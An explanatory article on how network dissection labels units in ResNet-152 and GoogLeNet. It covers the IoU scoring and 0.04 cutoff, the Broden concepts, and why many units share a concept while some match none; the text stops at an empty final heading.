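# Entangled units in ResNet and Inception: why many units share a concept and some match none

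## Background: units, the two architectures, and what a disentangled layer would be

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a long series of filters, each of which works on the output of the filters before it. Training sets these filters by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's answers agree with the labels on a large collection of example images. Researchers then have to find out what the filters respond to. One approach is to examine the network's internal channels, or units, one at a time for a human concept that each one matches, such as dogs, stripes or snow. This would give a complete reading of the network if every unit stood for one concept and every concept had one unit. ResNet and Inception only partly meet this condition. Researchers at Google introduced Inception in 2014, and researchers at Microsoft introduced ResNet in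 2015. Each design won that year's contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From an image to a stack of maps

The input to the network is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, for instance 3 × 3 positions deep enough to cover every channel of the input. The layer slides the filter across the grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. For filter *k* the result at position (*i*, *j*) is

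$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

where *x_c* is the input's channel *c*, the *w* are the filter's weights and *b_k* is a constant. The results for all positions form a new grid, the filter's activation map. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 such maps, and the next layer takes the whole stack as its input. A 3 × 3 filter in that next layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights and can draw on all 512 maps at once.

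A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning the filter together with the map it produces. Because the same weights apply at every position, a unit responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image, and the map shows where the pattern occurs. The chapter *Learned Features* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* also uses "unit" for a single position in a map and for an entire layer. The maps get coarser with depth. In the last layers of both networks, a 224 × 224 pixel image is reduced to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell represents a large patch of the image.

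Two further operations usually act on the sums before they reach the next layer. One is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). The resulting map is positive where the filter's sum was positive and zero everywhere else.

The other operation is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, the network computes the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the map and all images in the current small batch. After training they are constants, so the whole operation reduces to one multiplication and one addition per value.

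Suppose a unit's raw values average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and training has set γ = 1.5 and β = −1. A raw value of 8 becomes (8 − 4)/2 = 2, then 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. A raw value of 4 becomes 0, then −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. Only raw values above about 5.3 are nonzero in the map.

Ioffe and Szegedy considered a version of batch normalization that would also have removed correlations between units, but rejected it because it required too much computation. The version they adopted normalizes each unit separately, so it does nothing to reduce the overlap between two units that respond to nearly the same thing.

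### ResNet: adding to what is already there

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, were trying to solve a problem with depth. Past a certain point, adding layers to a plain network made it worse even on the images it was training on, although the extra layers could in principle have passed their input through unchanged. Their remedy was to make passing the input through the default. A residual block computes a correction *F*(**x**) to its input **x** and adds the two:

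$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{x} + F(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

In the deeper ResNets, the correction comes from a "bottleneck" of three convolutions. In the last stage of ResNet-152, a typical block starts with 2,048 channels. A layer of 1 × 1 filters, which mix channels at each position separately, reduces these to 512. A layer of 3 × 3 filters then processes the 512, and another layer of 1 × 1 filters expands them back to 2,048. Batch normalization follows each convolution. In the original design, the block adds the result to its input and applies a final ReLU to the sum. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a follow-up, argued for leaving the sum unchanged.

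The addition runs channel by channel, so channel 1,718 of a block's output is channel 1,718 of its input plus a correction. The final stage of ResNet-152 has three blocks, which dissection studies label res5a, res5b and res5c. The shortcut in res5a mixes channels because the block has to change their number. The shortcuts in res5b and res5c are plain copies, so each unit in res5c starts from the value of the same-numbered unit in res5b. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, He and colleagues found that the corrections were generally weaker than the outputs of comparable layers in plain networks, and weaker still in deeper ResNets. They did not report this measurement for ResNet-152, but if the result carries over, many units in res5c are slightly modified versions of units in res5b.

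### Inception: branches side by side

An Inception module does no adding. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, wanted each stage of the network to look at the image at several scales, so they sent the same input down four parallel branches:

- 1 × 1 filters alone;
- 1 × 1 filters that reduce the number of channels, then 3 × 3 filters;
- 1 × 1 filters that reduce the number of channels, then 5 × 5 filters;
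- max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, then 1 × 1 filters.

Every convolution ends in a ReLU. The module then joins the four sets of maps into one list of channels, which is the input to the next module. GoogLeNet, the network of this kind that the team entered in the 2014 contest, has nine Inception modules. People also call it Inception v1 because Google released later versions. It appeared some months before batch normalization, and the published design does not use it.

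The units of an Inception layer are more varied than those of a residual block because adjacent channels may come from filters of different sizes. Position also doesn't link units across modules, so channel 56 of one module has no special connection to channel 56 of the next.

The labelling method called network dissection, which gives a unit the name of the concept whose regions in labelled images best overlap the places where the unit is most active, has mostly looked at layers near the end of these networks. The project page by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, shows example units from these three:

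| Network | Layer | Units | Size of each map | Where the units come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | res5c | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | sum of the block's input and its correction |
| GoogLeNet | 4e | 832 | 14 × 14 | 256 + 320 + 128 + 128 from the four branches |
| GoogLeNet | 5b | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | 384 + 384 + 128 + 128 from the four branches |

### What "disentangled" would mean

In a fully disentangled layer, each unit stands for one concept and each concept has one unit. *Learned Features* gives the hypothetical example of channel 394 detecting skyscrapers, channel 121 dog snouts and channel 12 stripes at a 30-degree angle. In a fully entangled layer, every channel contributes to recognizing dog snouts and none is dedicated to them. Real layers fall in between. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used the one-to-one case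 as the ideal to measure against. They did not expect to find it, because earlier work had shown that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

Molnar illustrates the value of disentangled layers with a network that has to tell huskies from wolves. If the layers were disentangled, one could find the "husky" unit and check which units in the previous layer it depends on. Dependence on "dog snout" and "fluffy fur" would be reassuring, but dependence on "snow" would be a warning that the network will mistake a husky in a snowy field for a wolf. The book's *Introduction* cites 2016 work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin on a wolf-versus-dog classifier that relied on snow in the background, and adds that flaws of this sort did not lower performance on the test images.

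In the last convolutional layer of ResNet or GoogLeNet the check would be simple arithmetic. Both networks average each map into a single number and compute the score for a class as a weighted sum of those averages:

$$s_{\text{husky}} = b + \sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k$$

Suppose the snow unit averages 2 on a photograph and has a husky weight of −0.8, while the snout unit averages 1 and has a weight of +1.2. Snow then contributes −1.6 and the snout +1.2, for a total of −0.4. Anyone can see from these contributions that the snow makes the total negative.

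Suppose the two are entangled, so that unit A holds snow plus snout, which is 3, and unit B holds snow minus snout, which is 1. With weights of 0.2 and −1.0, the total is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, as before. Ignoring ReLU, the totals would match on every other photograph too, so the network does its job equally well. But neither unit's contribution shows the −1.6 due to snow. Someone who looked only at unit A and saw that it was active on snowy scenes and had a positive weight would conclude that snow raises the husky score.

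### Three ways to fall short

A layer can be represented as a grid with a row for every unit, a column for every concept, and a tick wherever a unit responds to a concept. In a fully disentangled layer, every row and every column has exactly one tick. A layer can depart from this in three ways that matter for interpreting its units.

Several units can match one concept, so that concept's column has more than one tick. The project page, for example, shows two dog detectors in the layer res5c, units 1,573 and 1,718. Units that share a label are duplicate detectors, whether or not they have the same function. In the husky example, a small weight on one snow unit would prove little, since there might be six more.

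A single unit can match several concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples from layer 4e of GoogLeNet, where unit 225 is active on horses and dogs, and unit 759 is active on jets and white ellipsoids. Horses and dogs are related, but when a unit's concepts are unrelated, the literature calls the unit polysemantic, or more plainly, "mixed". If one unit responded to both snow and bed linen, a weight on that unit would not show whether the network relies on snow.

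If a unit's row is empty, no concept in the vocabulary describes that unit. The unit may still be active and matter to the result, but we have no concept with which to label its share of the husky score.

A column can also be empty, when the network recognises something that no single unit matches. Units A and B above are a small example of this.

The number of units in a layer that share a label or have none depends partly on how many units and concepts there are. The dissection studies of 2017 and 2018 used an image collection called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, and gave each unit at most one label. ResNet's res5c layer has 2,048 units, so at least 851 of them must repeat another unit's label or go without one, whatever the network has learned. GoogLeNet's 4e and 5b layers each have fewer units than Broden has concepts, so any duplicate labels or unlabeled units there come from the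 network or from the fit between its units and Broden's concepts.

In *Learned Features*, Molnar writes that dissection showed that architectures like ResNet and Inception have units that react to particular concepts. However, the overlap between unit and concept is not very good, and often many units respond to the same concept while some respond to none. Molnar concludes that the channels are not completely disentangled and that "we cannot interpret them in isolation".

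That conclusion follows if "interpret" means tracing a decision the way the husky example does. When several units detect snow, the reader has to find them all and add up their effects. When some units match no concept, the reader cannot know how much of the score the named units leave out. A label on a single unit is still informative, because a unit that overlaps well with dogs does tend to be active on dogs. Bau and colleagues wrote on the project page that nobody yet fully understood whether interpretable units are evidence of a disentangled representation.

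The summary also leaves out mixed units, which arguably undermine a unit-by-unit reading more than duplicates do, since a duplicate's label can still be right. The chapter's own counts of shared and unmatched channels come from VGG, a simpler architecture from 2014, so the claim about ResNet and Inception has to rest on dissection results from those networks.

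## How dissection gives a unit a concept

The main dissection results for ResNet and GoogLeNet come from a procedure that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. The procedure treats each unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs. The network needs no further training and only has to process a large set of labelled images once.

### The labelled images

Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", merges five older image collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its labels fall into six categories:

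| Category | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | a region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | a region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | a region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | a region |

These add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because some words occur in more than one category. Software gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names. For the other labels, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

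A pixel can have several labels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit active there gains some overlap with all three concepts.

### From activations to a mask

For each unit *k*, the procedure turns activations into outlines in four steps:

1. Run every Broden image **x** through the network and record the unit's activation map *A_k*(**x**).
2. Find the threshold *T_k* that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image: *P*(*a_k* > *T_k*) = 0.005.
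3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Call the result *S_k*(**x**).
4. Mark every pixel where *S_k*(**x**) is at least *T_k*. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, *M_k*(**x**).

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit that produces large numbers has no advantage over one that produces small numbers. The threshold is strict enough that a unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions, which on a 7 × 7 map is about one position in every four images. In practice these positions cluster. For example, a bus unit might exceed its threshold at ten positions in a picture of a bus and at none in the next forty pictures.

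The outlines are rough because one cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels, and Zhou and colleagues warned that an enlarged map may also be a few pixels out of place. The threshold comes from the coarse maps but the mask comes from the enlarged ones, so the mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels.

### The score, the cutoff and the label

Let *L_c*(**x**) be the region of image **x** that has the label *c*. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's masks and the concept's regions:

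$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator counts the pixels in either. A score of 1 means the mask and concept coincide everywhere, and 0 means they never overlap. The formula adds the pixels over all images before it divides, so a unit that outlines one bus perfectly but misses all the others gets a low score.

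Bau and colleagues summed only over images that have at least one label in the same category as *c*. Otherwise, a dog in a texture photograph with no object labels would count against a dog unit.

In network dissection, a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this cutoff for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest score. The GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs therefore counts as a detector for only one of them. A unit that doesn't pass the cutoff for any concept gets no label.

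Bau and colleagues gave no derivation for the 0.04 cutoff. They reported that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the detector count for any one network.

### Why a good match can have a low score

Few concepts can score across the full range from 0 to 1, so a cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Bau and colleagues.

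Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%. If every pixel of the mask lies on the concept, the intersection is 0.5% and the union is 5%, so the IoU is 0.10, the highest possible for a mask of that size. If the mask falls at random, only 5% of it lands on the concept. The intersection is then 0.025%, the union is 5.475%, and the IoU is about 0.005.

In general, for a mask that covers a share *m* of the pixels and a concept that covers a share *c*:

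$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{best}} = \frac{\min(m,c)}{\max(m,c)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{mc}{m+c-mc}$$

With *m* at 0.5%, this gives:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 19% |
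| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

No unit can score 0.04 on a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. If sky covered 15% of the pixels, a unit whose mask lay wholly on sky would score 0.033 and get no label. A unit with only 12% of its mask on a concept that covers 1% of the pixels would pass.

The rule about categories complicates this, because a unit's share of the pixels in the relevant images can differ from 0.5%. A unit that is active mainly on close-ups of textures might cover 3% of the pixels in the images with texture labels, and a texture that also filled 3% of those pixels could then score anything up to 1. For colours, the unit's share stays near 0.5%, because every pixel has a colour. The eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so they average 9.1% each, and a colour of that size can score at most 0.055.

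In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objected that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only 30%, so that unit and concept "match only to 30%", and that the cutoff of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. He is right that the cutoff is unexplained. But a unit whose mask covers 0.5% of the pixels can't score above about 0.30 on a concept that covers 1.7%, even if the whole mask lies within the concept, so an IoU of 0.30 doesn't mean that the unit is wrong 70% of the time.

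A low score can still mean a poor match. An IoU of 0.10 is the highest possible for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, but for one that covers 0.5%, it means that only 18% of the unit's mask overlaps the concept. Readers need to know the concept's area as well as the score to tell these cases apart.

Small scores could also be due to luck, as Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. For a mask of 0.5%, the chance score never exceeds 0.005, so the cutoff is at least eight times higher. This makes luck less of a concern for a concept chosen in advance than for the best of more than a thousand concepts, because testing more concepts makes a high score by chance more likely. Bykov and colleagues checked how well IoU separates right labels from wrong ones, using the output units of a network trained to detect objects. The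 correct labels had an average IoU of 0.84, and randomly chosen wrong labels had 0.008.

The strict threshold also affects what kind of label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues tried masks from 0.25% to 4% on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an earlier and smaller network. The loosest masks produced more labels for colours and textures, and the tightest missed some objects. Two of their units matched paintings and horses at 0.5%, but both matched "brown" best when the threshold was loose enough. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same shift towards colours in 100 randomly chosen units. It attributes the shift to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation, and rejects mask size alone as an explanation.

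Concept size probably matters more than that account suggests. Enlarging the mask from 0.5% to 4% of the pixels raises the highest possible IoU from 0.05 to 0.40 for a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25 for a concept that covers 1%. Large concepts would gain from larger masks even if the units responded to just one thing.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues compared dissection's labels with human descriptions of the units in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. In earlier work, raters had looked at the image patches where each unit was most active and written a short phrase for the unit. Other raters judged whether each phrase was valid, and units whose phrases passed counted as interpretable.

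For each interpretable unit, raters then saw a word or phrase and fifteen images with the most active patches highlighted. They voted on whether the word or phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or dissection had supplied it.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
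| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Dissection worked best in the last layer, conv5, and worst in the first, conv1. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there well.

Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by category shows a weak spot in conv5 too. Raters accepted 75% of dissection's labels for object units and 86% for scene units, but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of human descriptions of those texture units, so people had no trouble seeing what the units had in common. Some disagreements were milder, such as the one over a conv4 unit that dissection labeled "crosswalk" and a person described as "horizontal lines".

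The 71% excludes the 62 conv5 units that people could not interpret. It also comes from AlexNet, so applying it to ResNet or GoogLeNet is an extrapolation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes precise another limitation of the raters' task. Raters who see only the most active patches can judge how often the concept is present when the unit is active, but not how often the unit stays inactive when the concept is present. For a unit that responds only to dogs, they would have to accept "animal", since every patch contains an animal. The acceptance rates therefore show that a label fits the unit's strongest responses, but not whether the label is too broad.

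### The 2020 version: a second network supplies the labels

The 2017 procedure works only on images in which every region is already labeled. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by comparing units with the output of a segmentation network, which is trained to label the pixels of an image. This let them dissect a scene classifier on photographs from its own dataset, as well as a network that generates images.

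They also changed the mask to cover the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. They used 1,825 concepts, most of them parts, and many of these parts are just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. They dropped scenes and textures. They computed the score over all the images, with no rule about categories, and kept the cutoff at 4%.

Doubling the mask size doubles the highest IoU a large concept can reach. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels can now reach 0.20, and concepts that cover up to 25% can qualify. The highest score available by chance also doubles, to 0.01. An IoU of 0.05 or a count of detectors therefore doesn't mean the same thing in the 2017 and 2020 results.

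The segmentation network makes mistakes: its average IoU was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. A unit may score badly because the segmentation network outlined the object badly, or score well because both make the same mistakes. These figures also help put the units' scores in proportion, since even a network trained specifically to outline objects, with no limit on the size of its outlines, averages less than 25% on them.

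One of the 2020 results is direct evidence that a unit can detect fairly well whether an object is in an image even if it outlines the object poorly and so has a low IoU. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. Bau and colleagues used the unit's highest activation in each image to test for airplanes in ImageNet, which the network was not trained on. A single threshold separated the two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

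How much depends on who or what supplies the labels? La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, compared three sources on 512 units of ResNet18, a small ResNet. Their labels were formulas of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". For each unit's highest range of activations, the average IoU was:

- 0.070 with human labels;
- 0.065 with a segmentation network that has a fixed list of concepts;
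- 0.079 with one that accepts any concept the user names.

Replacing the human labels made little difference to the average score, although individual units can still get different labels from different sources.

### Tests of IoU as a score

IoU is one of many ways to score a label, and recent work has compared them. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall, here the share of the unit's active pictures that contain the concept, is perfect for "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of the concept's pictures on which the unit is active, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

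They turned this into two tests for 18 scores. In the first, they took the correct concept for a unit and randomly deleted half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they randomly added labels until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. On real units from vision and language models, IoU fell for 93.6% of units in the first test and 99.8% in the second. Recall, which the AlexNet raters were in effect measuring, fell for 98.7% in the first and none in the second. Only five of the 18 scores, including IoU, passed both tests.

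IoU did less well when the task was to pick out the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they knew, such as the output unit for each class, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. IoU got 0.814 and ordinary correlation got 0.877, where 1 is perfect. The researchers think IoU scored lower because it reduces each activation to "above the threshold" or "below" and no single threshold suits every unit. IoU scored lower even though they tuned its threshold for each setting, whereas dissection uses the same percentage throughout. The units in these tests produced one number per input rather than a map, so the results apply more to the formula than to dissection's use of it on pixels.

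Bykov and colleagues got a much worse result for dissection. When they applied it to the 1,000 output units of networks trained on ImageNet, it named the right class for only 19.2% of the units in ResNet18 and 19.7% in GoogLeNet. Their own method, INVERT, got 73.2% and 82.2%. INVERT scores a label by the probability that the unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it.

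This setting was unfavourable for dissection. The concept regions came from bounding boxes, which include background. With 1,000 equally common classes, each class also fills at most about 0.1% of the pixels, so a mask covering 0.5% of them lies mostly outside the right class, even for a perfect unit. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, dissection named about 95% of the output units correctly. INVERT's score is also not clearly better in general. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it often did not fall when they made the concept too narrow, and that it ranked the labels of known units less reliably than IoU did, at 0.757.

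Inside the network, the two scores can give quite different labels. For unit 205 in the third stage of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, "car" had the best IoU, while INVERT gave the label "ocean". The IoU for "ocean" was zero, yet ocean pictures were among those with the highest average activation, probably because the unit is moderately active across large areas of water without exceeding its threshold there. Labels in that stage are weak in any case, as Bykov and colleagues found an average best IoU of 0.012 for its units, far below the cutoff, compared with 0.058 in the fourth and last stage.

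In the preprint *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025, revised May 2026), La Rosa and Gilpin report that IoU is still the standard score for methods that compare locations and that a 0.5% mask is still common. They also found a separate source of error in labels that combine several concepts. There are too many possible formulas to check, so earlier methods extended only a few promising ones at each step. Where concepts overlap, this search missed the formula with the highest IoU in 10% to 40% of cases. The original procedure avoids this problem because it compares each unit with every concept in Broden, so any misleading label comes from the mask, the score or the vocabulary.

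## What the counts show for ResNet and GoogLeNet

Dissection reduces a layer to three counts:

- *N*, the number of units in the layer;
- *D*, the number of detectors, meaning units that pass the cutoff for at least one concept;
- *U*, the number of unique detectors, meaning different concepts that have at least one detector.

The number of unmatched units is *N* − *D*, and the average number of units per matched concept is *D*/*U*. In a fully disentangled layer whose concepts were all in the vocabulary, *N*, *D* and *U* would be equal. But a layer where they are equal isn't necessarily disentangled, because a unit that mixes concepts still counts as one detector with one label.

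VGG-16's last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units. For the version trained on ImageNet, *Learned Features* reports 193 unmatched units, so *D* is 512 − 193 = 319, or 62% of the layer. Of those 319 detectors, 91 are dog detectors. Even if each of the other 228 detected a concept that no other unit did, *U* would be only 229, so the average number of detectors per concept, *D*/*U*, is at least 319/229, or about 1.4.

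An average can hide an uneven spread. If *U* were 100, for example, *D*/*U* would be 3.2, but the 99 concepts other than "dog" would average only 2.3 units each.

### ResNet-152: many detectors, few objects

The clearest published counts for ResNet-152 cover only objects, one of Broden's six categories. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), Zhou, Bau and Torralba dissected the last convolutional layers of ResNet and AlexNet. They compared versions trained on ImageNet with versions trained on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by scene type, such as kitchen or coast. Workshop slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, titled *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, list the same totals as object units.

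| Network | Training images | Units (*N*) | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Object detectors as a share of units | Detectors per matched object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 42% | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 38% | 9.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 19% | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 32% | 2.0 |

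On ImageNet, ResNet has over 17 times as many object detectors as AlexNet but fewer than four times as many object concepts. Most of the additional detectors repeat a label that another unit already has.

These figures put only an upper limit on the number of unmatched units. In the ImageNet version of ResNet, 1,190 units are not object detectors, but some of them will have a label for a scene, part, material, texture or colour.

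According to the workshop paper, training on Places produces more object detectors than training on ImageNet. For AlexNet, this is true of both the number of detector units and the number of unique detectors. For ResNet, it is true only of unique detectors, because the Places version matches nine more objects but has 84 fewer detector units. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of Places to the many objects in a scene, which make many kinds of detectors useful for classifying scenes.

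Training also affects which object has the most detectors. In both ImageNet networks, dogs have the most. In the Places networks, water has the most in AlexNet and airplanes have the most in ResNet, where Freiesleben reports up to 37 airplane units, four times the average for a matched object. The workshop paper shows the number for each object only as bars in a chart. The scale for the ImageNet ResNet runs to 150, so that network probably has more than a hundred dog units.

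In ResNet-152, objects with more detectors did not generally have better ones. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of detectors for each object and their average IoU.

### GoogLeNet: a bar in a chart and ten scores

The two main dissection papers show GoogLeNet's number of unique detectors only in bar charts, without the exact values. The charts cover versions trained on ImageNet and on two editions of Places, with 205 and 365 scene types. GoogLeNet ranks below ResNet and VGG and above AlexNet, but *D*/*U* can't be calculated exactly from the bars.

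Scores for individual units are available. The project page by Bau and colleagues lists two units for each of five concepts in networks trained on Places365:

| Concept | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142, 0.087 | 0.137, 0.115 | 0.070, 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216, 0.193 | 0.203, 0.108 | 0.205, 0.112 |
| Train | 0.293, 0.255 | 0.145, 0.143 | 0.126, 0.058 |
| Plant | 0.126, 0.092 | 0.139, 0.105 | 0.086, 0.068 |
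| Airplane | 0.172, 0.156 | 0.164, 0.144 | 0.150, 0.077 |
| Average of the ten | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.102 |

These are the two best matches for each concept, so any other unit with the same label scores lower. ResNet's lead comes largely from its two train units. Without their train units, ResNet averages 0.148 and GoogLeNet averages 0.139.

### Ranking the architectures

Bau and colleagues measured a network's interpretability by the number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer. ResNet ranked first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, and it ranked second, behind ResNet.

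Both papers suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. This fits the gap between AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and the other networks, but it fits the order of the others less well. The 161-layer DenseNet ranks below the 152-layer ResNet, and the 22-layer GoogLeNet ranks below the 16-layer VGG.

Width is another possible explanation, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that counting unique detectors might favour large networks. They also plotted *U*/*N*, the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units, and VGG came first on this measure.

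The reversal is largely due to the different sizes of the networks' last layers. VGG's has 512 units, GoogLeNet's has 1,024 and ResNet's has 2,048, so ResNet would need four times as many unique detectors as VGG to equal its ratio. Because Broden has only 1,197 concepts, ResNet's ratio could never exceed 58%, while VGG's could in principle reach 100%. The same effect appears in the object counts. On Places, ResNet matches more than twice as many objects as AlexNet, but its ratio is 4% and AlexNet's is 16%.

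Zhou and colleagues preferred the plain count because it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a layer can detect. Neither measure, however, compares networks at equal width.

For a rough comparison of object coverage at equal width, suppose we pick 256 of the 2,048 units in the Places version of ResNet at random, to match AlexNet's width. For an object with *n* detectors, the chance of picking none of them is about (7/8)^*n*. If the 774 detectors were spread evenly over the 84 objects, about 59 objects would keep at least one detector. If they were spread as unevenly as possible, with no object having more than 37, about 27 would. AlexNet matches 40 objects, which is between these two figures, so we can't tell from the published totals which network covers more objects for its width.

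Bau and colleagues tested width directly on AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, which combine the whole image's features before the final answer, and enlarged the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. The new network classified scenes about as well as the old one and had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Width therefore raises the number of unique detectors only up to a point, and a ResNet with a narrower last layer might lose fewer of them than the cut in width suggests.

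Chance in training is probably a smaller concern. When Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random starting weights, the number of unique detectors stayed similar. They did not report the same check for ResNet or GoogLeNet, so a small gap between two neighbours in the ranking is less certain to persist after retraining.

### Would a different cutoff change the order?

Neither paper gives the counts behind the claim that the networks rank in the same order at other IoU cutoffs. The experiment with looser and tighter masks varied a different threshold, and only on AlexNet.

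The thirty scores on the project page allow a small test. At the usual cutoff of 0.04 every unit passes, so the three networks tie. Stricter cutoffs separate them:

| Cutoff | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 units, 5 concepts | 10 units, 5 concepts | 10 units, 5 concepts |
| 0.10 | 8 units, 5 concepts | 10 units, 5 concepts | 4 units, 3 concepts |
| 0.13 | 7 units, 4 concepts | 7 units, 5 concepts | 2 units, 2 concepts |
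| 0.20 | 3 units, 2 concepts | 1 unit, 1 concept | 1 unit, 1 concept |

GoogLeNet does at least as well as VGG at every cutoff here, although VGG ranks higher in the full count. ResNet has two fewer units than GoogLeNet at 0.10 and one fewer concept at 0.13, but is ahead at 0.20. If other concepts followed the same pattern as these five, GoogLeNet would rank above VGG at a cutoff of 0.10.

This is weak evidence, because Bau and colleagues chose the five concepts as illustrations, and some of the GoogLeNet and VGG units come from earlier layers than the ones in the ranking. But there is also a general reason to expect the order to change somewhat with the cutoff. With a mask of 0.5% of the pixels, raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.10 rules out every concept that covers between 5% and 12.5% of the pixels. A network with many detectors for large things would therefore lose more detectors than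 a network with detectors for small things. The claim that the order is stable may well be right for networks that are far apart in the ranking, such as ResNet and AlexNet, but checking it for VGG and GoogLeNet requires the missing counts.

### Two readings of the same layer

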